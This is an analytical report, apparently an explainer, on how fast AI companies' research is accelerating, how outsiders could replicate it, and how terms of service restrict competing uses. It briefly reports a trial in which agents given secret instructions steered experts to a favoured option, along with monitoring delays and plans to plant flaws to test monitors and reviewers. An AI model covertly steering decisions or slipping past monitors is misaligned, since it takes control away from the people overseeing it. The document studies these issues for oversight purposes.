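Reviewers can also be slow to act on a problem once they catch it. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring such delays. They also propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work to see how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, much as American airport security projects images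 of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

The paper treats the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. The figure can't show that, because at AL4 a human supervises and approves the work. The paper later acknowledges that people still set the overall direction and make the important release decisions.

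Pistillo and colleagues also write that companies expect to complete Handoff between 2027 and 2028, citing OpenAI's September post. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that it says would work under human supervision. Reaching that target would not complete Handoff as Pistillo and colleagues define it.

Better evidence comes from accounts of who had the ideas. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only meaningful role left to a human. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the models helped to implement them.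 For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as its November post, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that comes out of a conversation, even between two people. Taken at face value, the recollections suggest that models had begun to contribute ideas in one part of the process within a few months.

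A person in charge of decisions may also have less control than it appears. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which experts worked with AI agents that had secret instructions to favour a particular option. The experts chose that option 86% of the time. The trial did not show that agents do this without instructions, but it suggests that a person can formally make a decision that the model has largely determined.

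### From faster tasks to faster research

None of these figures measures how much faster a company's research goes, but Amdahl's law gives a rough idea. Say that execution, which means writing code and running experiments, takes 60% of a project's time, and that a model makes it ten times faster. The remaining 40% takes as long as before, and execution shrinks from 60% to 6%. The overall speed-up is

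1 / (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2

If execution takes 50% of the time instead, the project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. For a tenfold speedup in execution to double the project's pace, execution has to take about 56% of the time. If it takes less than half, even instant execution cannot double the pace.

The calculation also shows why companies keep delegating more. In the 60% case, making execution twenty times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.3. If the model takes on more of the project, so that 80% of it goes ten times faster, the speed-up rises to 3.6. Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to an Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues cite. An idle session matters little when a researcher has several open, but so much waiting suggests that people's attention is already the scarce resource.

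Checking the model's work reduces the gain. If review adds time equal to 10% of the original project, the speed-up in the 60% case falls from 2.2 to 1.8. But the formula assumes that researchers do the same project. When experiments take less work, they may run many more, and some of those will be worth running.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than these numbers. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that staff reported an average fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's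 gain is not the whole company's.

OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff points to a smaller effect. It asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone indifferent between a full team without agents and 60% of a team with them is treating the agents as multiplying the team's labour by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, so this is only a rough guide, but it made people weigh the agents against something else they need, and the result is far below twelve.

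Even a reliable measure of individual productivity would not show how much faster the company improves its models. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it had observed, or about fortyfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is very sceptical of this estimate. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and suggests that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project would put the figure at around eight. By the post's own guess, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, so the post doubts the fourfold figure as well. The disagreement is partly about how far research depends on labour and how far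 on compute.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training and compute data, interviews, and scores for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

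The most concrete evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The acceleration in Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR attributes the higher figure to data from newer models that haven't been released yet. An outsider who tracks only released models would therefore see less acceleration than Anthropic does.

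METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, again very uncertain, that AI use accounted for about 80% of it. Most of that contribution came from people working with AI assistance, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

METR also gave reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. The estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

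OpenAI's equivalent figure is much smaller. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. The comparison period differs from METR's and already includes much of the recent industry-wide speed-up, so the two results don't show that Anthropic's models help with research more than OpenAI's do.

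Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

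If he is right, knowing how to use a model for AI R&D is itself valuable, and a subscription to Claude doesn't include that knowledge.

### Thresholds for AI R&D

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with AI R&D thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares their policies with those of nine other companies. The versions in force in December 2025 differ in what they count and what they require.

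| Policy | Threshold | What the policy prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (since replaced) | The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Stronger security for the weights, and a written case explaining how Anthropic has reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals |
| | The model could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability | Still stronger security |
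| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, "High" | The model's effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI R&D, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
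| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost | The same review, with still stronger security |

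Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, which a company can test before release. Others concern how the pace of research has already changed, which it can measure only afterwards. If the pace is rising quickly, the company will get this evidence after staff have already been using the model for months.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now applies one test of each kind. The substitution test is whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a model adds little labour if its compute costs more than a researcher's salary or if it needs constant correction. The doubling test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. A model can fail the substitution test and still pass the doubling test. For example, the project in the arithmetic above goes 2.2 times faster while people still do all the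 planning and judging.

The evidence still clearly indicates that the substitution test has not been met. People direct most of the work closely, and METR found that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers. The doubling test is much closer, since METR's best estimate of the overall acceleration is 1.9. If AI caused only 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But these figures compare a whole year with the period before it, and METR found that AI's contribution was growing, so the pace by October may well have been higher. The range of uncertainty easily includes two.

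People who have read the same report can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. In a filing for its planned share sale on 2 November, Anthropic said only that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. It also said that it was considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions, which it did not specify, as agents take on more AI R&D.

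OpenAI's position has also become harder to read. In its February 2026 card for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, it placed the model below High for self-improvement. The November report includes a poll that compares a later model with something close to the High threshold. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll doesn't settle whether the newer model has reached High, because it records the preferences of a small group and the threshold concerns the effect on every researcher. But it doesn't support a claim that the model is still below High. OpenAI's Critical level is much further away, since 17% faster progress is far short of a fivefold speed-up.

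Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. That assessment came before Google's newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and before the large rise in internal use that Anthropic and OpenAI recorded in 2026.

McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its policy.

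## Can an outsider repeat the developer's research with the same model?

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are for staff who use a model alongside the company's own code, chips and past results. An outsider can buy access to the same model, or nearly the same one, but has to supply everything else. Tests by outside researchers suggest that a model can now do most of the engineering an outsider needs. It is much worse at choosing what to investigate and judging whether a result is good.

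### Replicating published papers

The simplest test is whether a model can reproduce research that has already been written up. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this at OpenAI with 20 papers chosen for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent received a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and had to write all the code and rerun the experiments. It was allowed to use the web but not the authors' own code. The testers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine to tell reproduced results from numbers the agent had typed in.

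An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the testers automated the grading. For each paper, they worked with one of its authors to break the replication into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all. Each checks whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The score is the weighted share of requirements met. A language model did the grading for about $66 per attempt. On attempts that people had also graded, its F1 score, which balances false passes against missed ones, was 0.83 out of 1.

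The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With a different scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking depended partly on the scaffold. For three of the papers, the testers recruited people with or pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

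These scores are out of date. The best model tested came out in 2024, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that frontier models now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. A higher score from a newer model would be harder to interpret, because the papers and most of their code have been online long enough for the model to have trained on them.

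This kind of replication mainly saves a rival time. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400.

### Answering open questions

Matching a developer's unpublished research is harder than reproducing a published paper, because the outsider has to find the idea first. Kirgis and colleagues designed a test of this, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

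Other teams have sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review instead. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, because a team can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also disagree a lot. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

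Both questions in the shadow evaluation came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, by a team that included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. It sought a way to raise an alarm when such a model has become less accurate on new data, before the correct answers are known.

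Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 in credits for its own use, a separate GPU budget, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could delegate work to other copies of the model and get its drafts reviewed by another copy and by outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors helped set the budgets, which were meant to be enough for a serious answer.

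The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the Personas paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1.

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. People stepped in to repair a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 researchers who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

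The research went wrong early, when the agents dropped their opening ideas after small, weak experiments. Both authors thought those ideas were sensible and close to their own. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then claimed that nothing inside the model could provide a useful alarm and wrote its paper around that negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

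The agents also made poor use of criticism. The reviewing copy of the model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with a different approach. The model may be better at recognising weak research than at repairing it. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviewer was judging quality or would have rejected any paper.

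Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. Both exceeded the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold was responsible. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it also contributed nothing new.

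Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. One member of the core team co-wrote the TabPFN paper, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases probably don't explain scores as low as 1 and 2, especially as the reviewing model raised similar objections. A more serious limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on this kind of open-ended research. If it mostly consists of improving measurable scores, failing at open-ended research matters less.

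### Speeding up the training of a small model

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research agents, has tested that more measurable kind of work. It used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In the version it chose, contestants may change only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors) and a few related settings. Whoever reaches a fixed loss in the fewest training steps wins.

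Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 NVIDIA H200 GPU-hours. That is little compute by frontier standards, since a single Tencent job lost more GPU time to slow machines. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

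The agents were good at combining and tuning methods that people had already posted to the contest's public repository. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on its baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for direction, although its instructions were to carry on alone, and it sat idle for about 22 hours of its first session.

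A later and larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, removed internet access. It covered 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200s. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
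| Kimi K3 (open-weight), best scaffold | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |

Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and used about 1,670 GPU-hours, which a small company could afford. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all of them found the same useful ideas. The better models ran more careful experiments. They repeated borderline tests before trusting the results, went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced.

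Prime Intellect warns that the results vary a lot between runs, and it isn't convinced that methods found this way would carry over to large models. Some of Fable 5's lead may also come from training on similar tasks, as METR suspected of the later Mythos 5.1.

None of these teams set out to test whether a model can reproduce its own developer's research, and none compared outside researchers working with and without a model. The results therefore measure what agents can do largely on their own, not how much they would speed up a rival's staff. ATTUNE, in which Amazon used Anthropic's models to speed up its own training jobs, is still the closest case to a rival's staff using them. It succeeded at a task with a clear numerical target, which fits the pattern in the other tests.

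### What the outsider still lacks

Compute for experiments is the largest gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers have estimated similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. On those figures, a rival with just enough compute for the final run would need about another nine times that amount to work out how to train the model.

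Running the agents takes compute too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A customer has to buy the equivalent at list prices.

The outsider also works without the developer's code and data. Even the papers in PaperBench left out enough detail that their authors had to write clarifications, and frontier developers publish far less. An agent inside the company can read the code that implements the method, while an outside agent has to guess the missing details or try several versions, unless its owner has a mature codebase of its own, as Amazon does.

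Records of failed experiments are easy to overlook. In his review of the TabPFN paper, Nguyen wrote that he knew from his own experience in the field that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent had spent part of its six days finding out something it could have learned at the start from an experienced colleague or a good set of notes. A frontier developer has years of such notes. The public sometimes has them for small-scale work too. Prime Intellect, for example, released the logs of its roughly 10,000 runs.

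Finally, an outsider who subscribes on release day starts with a model that the developer's researchers may already have used for months.

### Can the model reveal how its developer works?

An outsider lacks information, among other things, and the model might supply it if its training data included the developer's internal code and documents.

The Prime Intellect runs without internet access give some indirect evidence on whether models have absorbed their developers' unpublished methods. The contest asked models to spend days looking for better training methods. If Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol had absorbed an unpublished optimiser from its developer, the contest would have been a likely place for it to appear. Prime Intellect found that every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature.

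This is weak evidence that the models do not disclose their developers' secret methods. A method that helps a frontier training run may do nothing for a tiny model, and Prime Intellect did not ask the models what their developers do. It also could not have recognised a secret method that resembled a published one.

A rival would still have to check any claims it got from the model. A claim about an optimiser can be checked with a few inexpensive runs on a small model, but checking a claim about how to keep a job stable on tens of thousands of chips takes a cluster of that size. Companies already close to the frontier are therefore best placed to use a leaked frontier method.

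### How far can labour make up for missing compute?

Suppose that the model really does give a rival as much research labour as the developer has. How far behind the rival stays then depends on whether extra labour can replace missing compute. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A simple one for AI research is

R = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

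R is research output, K is compute for research, and L is research labour from people and models together. The two 0.5s give compute and labour equal weight. The important number is s, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is near zero, extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. When s is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The exponent r is calculated from s. At s = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, R = K^0.5 × L^0.5.

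Set the developer's K and L to 1, so that its output is also 1. The rival has L = 1 and K = 0.1. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and the rival's output is

R = 1 / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/5.5 = 0.18

The table gives the result for two other values of s, and for a rival that somehow obtains ten times the developer's labour.

| s | Output with a tenth of the compute and equal labour | Output with a tenth of the compute and ten times the labour |
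|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 302% |

With equal labour, the rival stays well behind in every case, but the cases differ more when it buys extra labour. If s is 0.5, no amount of labour can lift the rival above 20% of the developer's output. If s is 2, a rival that buys enough good research labour could overcome the developer's tenfold advantage in chips.

The equal weights are a guess that probably overstates the rival's output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. For a company that spends efficiently, the weights at s = 1 equal the shares of spending. If the other two-thirds went to compute, the rival's output falls from 32% to 22%. In the median answers to OpenAI's staff survey, losing 40% of headcount was as bad as losing 30% of compute, which also implies a compute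 weight above half, about 0.59 at s = 1.

Estimates of s conflict sharply. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The companies moved strongly towards compute, which gave an estimate of 2.58. At that value, the rival in the example reaches 46% of the developer's output.

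Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth of frontier models, since bigger models need bigger experiments. In this version, K is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept shifting towards compute, as if they could not manage with fewer experiments. The estimate of s fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, the scarcer input limits output, and the rival produces 10%.

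Both estimates depend on rough data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which research used close to nine times as much compute as training, although the two sources may define research compute differently. The estimates of s would change if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor. The second estimate is more fragile because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

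Other work mostly assumes a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets s between compute and scientists at 1, then tests how much its conclusions depend on that choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value below 1 for a different quantity, how well research tasks replace one another. Cunningham and colleagues give no estimate of their own and call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive.

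The outside tests hint that s is high for small-scale work. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led the speedrun when Prime Intellect compared models after equal numbers of experiments, so better labour got more out of the same compute. But each experiment used little compute, and the result may not hold when a single informative test needs thousands of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if s is 0.5 and by 46% if s is 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, because output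 would rise 1.8-fold if s is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if s is 2, but managers would have to imagine a team of a size that few of them have ever run.

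## What do terms of service forbid, and how are they enforced?

An outsider must accept the developer's terms of service before using a frontier model for research, and most large developers' terms forbid customers from building competing models. Some of these bans are narrow, while others, read literally, would cover a student's machine-learning homework. Developers may struggle to enforce the bans in court and have mostly relied on closing accounts and ending contracts.

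### What the clauses cover

Anthropic sells Claude under two sets of terms. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to individuals, including Claude Pro subscribers, and bar them from developing competing products or services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Its *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies and to anyone with an API key. These customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's express approval. They also may not help anyone else do so.

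The consumer wording is ambiguous. A user could argue that the examples after "including" must still be competing products, so training a non-competing model is allowed. Anthropic could argue that it listed model training as a form of competition, whatever the model is for. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reads the clause the second way and calls it "absurdly broad". The commercial wording avoids this ambiguity because it mentions only competing models.

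OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individuals from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and its terms for teachers repeat the ban. Its business agreement contains the same ban with two exceptions, at least in the May 2025 version. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and they may customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms, lists a newer version of the business agreement that took effect in January 2026.

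OpenAI's restriction applies only to outputs, but it is still broad because OpenAI counts anything the service returns as output, including a diagnosis of a slow training run. A rival that acts on the diagnosis is arguably using output to develop a competing model. The more important difference is that OpenAI bans only the development of competing models, whereas Anthropic bans using its services to develop competing products of any kind. A company could break Anthropic's terms by using Claude to build a rival coding tool, even if it never trained a model.

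*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compared the terms of eight developers as they stood in 2024. Google barred customers from using its service to develop competing models and from trying to extract or replicate the underlying models. Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, barred the use of the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, whether or not it competed with Meta's. Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required developers of derived models to start their models' names with "Llama". OpenAI describes xAI's terms as similar to its own.

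| Terms | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Develop competing products or services, with the training of any AI model as an example | None |
| Anthropic, commercial (2026) | Build competing products or services, or train competing models | Uses that Anthropic has approved |
| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | Use outputs to develop competing models | None |
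| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Use outputs to develop competing models | Undistributed models that classify or organise data; OpenAI's own fine-tuning service |
| Google, Gemini API (May 2024) | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None in the clause |
| Meta, Llama 2 (July 2023) | Use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model | Llama 2 and models derived from it |

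None of these clauses exempts research.

### A rival, a university group and a shop

An engineer at a rival laboratory breaks Anthropic's commercial terms when she uses Claude to speed up the training of a competing model. If she asks an OpenAI model for the same help, she breaks OpenAI's terms when she applies the answer. She may still ask either company's model to fix the payroll software. Much ordinary engineering falls between these cases, such as work on a storage system that serves both the training cluster and the company's website, and the terms don't say how to treat it.

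Taken alone, the wording of Anthropic's terms would forbid Amazon's use of Claude in ATTUNE, because Amazon also develops its own models. But Anthropic may well have approved it, since the terms allow for approval and large customers often negotiate their own contracts. The published terms are therefore a poor guide to what the biggest customers are allowed to do.

A university group has less room to negotiate. If it trains a small language model partly on text from a frontier model and publishes the weights with its paper, anyone could download the new model and use it in place of a paid one. The group sells nothing, but none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms defines competition. Which terms apply also depends on how the group pays for access. A student who collects the text through Claude Pro comes under the wording about "any" model, while a colleague who runs the same experiment with an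 API key comes under the narrower commercial clause.

Collecting the text through a chat subscription would cause a further problem, because Anthropic bars consumers from automated access without an API key and OpenAI bars them from extracting output automatically. Henderson and Lemley argue that such restrictions discourage good-faith research. The group's safest course is to ask for permission or use a model whose licence allows the work.

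The shop has the most innocent purpose. It asks a model to label 50,000 pairs of searches and products as relevant or irrelevant, then trains a search ranker on the labels. The ranker does not obviously compete with anything Anthropic or OpenAI sells, and OpenAI's exception for models that organise data probably covers it anyway. If the shop sold the ranker to other shops, it would lose the exception and have to argue that the ranker doesn't compete.

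The shop could still get into trouble if an employee produced the labels with a personal Claude Pro account, because the broad reading of the consumer terms forbids training any machine-learning model with Claude. According to Henderson and Lemley, Microsoft's 2024 terms for Copilot were stricter still. They barred customers from using the service or its data to create, train or improve any other AI service, competing or not.

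These companies seem very unlikely to pursue the shop. But when the wording covers so many harmless customers, the developer decides in practice who has broken the rules.

### Contract and copyright

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that AI developers mostly have contracts, with little or no copyright to support them. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a protected work without permission.

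Developers generally claim no ownership of the text or code their models write for customers, and Henderson and Lemley think they probably couldn't under current law. The model weights are numbers produced by a training program, and a court might treat them as purely functional, which would put them outside copyright.

Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs, "if any", to the customer on condition that the customer complies with the terms. In theory, a customer who breaks the terms loses the assignment, but if Anthropic has no copyright in the outputs, the customer loses nothing.

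A contract also doesn't bind third parties who obtain the text. Suppose a customer posts thousands of model answers online, and a laboratory that never agreed to the terms downloads the answers and trains on them. The developer might have a claim against the customer, but without copyright in the answers it has no obvious claim against the laboratory.

Even a customer who agreed to the terms may have a defence. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, which is called copyright preemption. Contract law is state law. If a developer sues a customer for copying outputs that copyright law leaves free to copy, some courts will refuse to enforce the promise not to copy, because that would give the developer the equivalent of a copyright. Others will treat the promise like any other contract. The result depends on which federal appeals court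 covers the region.

Developers could also turn to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. Henderson and Lemley expect neither to help much. They also think that clauses against competition are more vulnerable to legal challenge than clauses against harmful use, partly because of competition law.

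They argue that developers doubt their own terms, and point out that by late 2024 no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction, although customers routinely broke the terms. For example, the terms of open image models would forbid intimate images of people without their consent, but the models' makers sued none of the many people who made such images. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that misused such models.

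This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawsuits are expensive and a company may not want to sue its own customers in public. Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration, so a developer could win or lose a claim without a public ruling. However, both reserve the right to ask a court to stop misuse, and a developer confident in its terms would have good reason to do so against a rival.

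Their legal argument also applies better to distillation than to research labour, because preemption is mainly about copying. An engineer who asks Claude to speed up a training run copies nothing of value to Anthropic, but she breaks a promise about how she would use the service. Henderson and Lemley themselves note that the law treats access to information differently from copying it. Anthropic's clause on accessing the service may therefore be safer from preemption than OpenAI's clause on using the output, though courts could still reject Anthropic's clause because it restrains competition.

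In the best-known dispute since then, Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that under cross-examination Musk admitted that his AI company, xAI, had trained its models on OpenAI's output. A jury ruled against him in May 2026, but the case was about OpenAI's founding mission, so the court had no reason to decide whether OpenAI's terms were enforceable.

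Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those. They call clauses against competition "noxious" as public policy. Some lawmakers instead rely on contracts. California's AI Transparency Act makes developers require their licensees, by contract, to keep the features that identify AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled them must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

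### What a developer could recover

Even if a court or arbitrator upheld the terms, damages might be modest. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit doesn't apply to third-party claims. If a rival paid Anthropic $200,000 over those 12 months and saved $5 million by using the model, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000.

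OpenAI can claim more under its May 2025 agreement. A customer who breaks the restrictions can owe lost profits, and the 12-month limit does not apply to wilful misconduct. A rival that knowingly trained on OpenAI's output could therefore face a claim far larger than what it had paid OpenAI.

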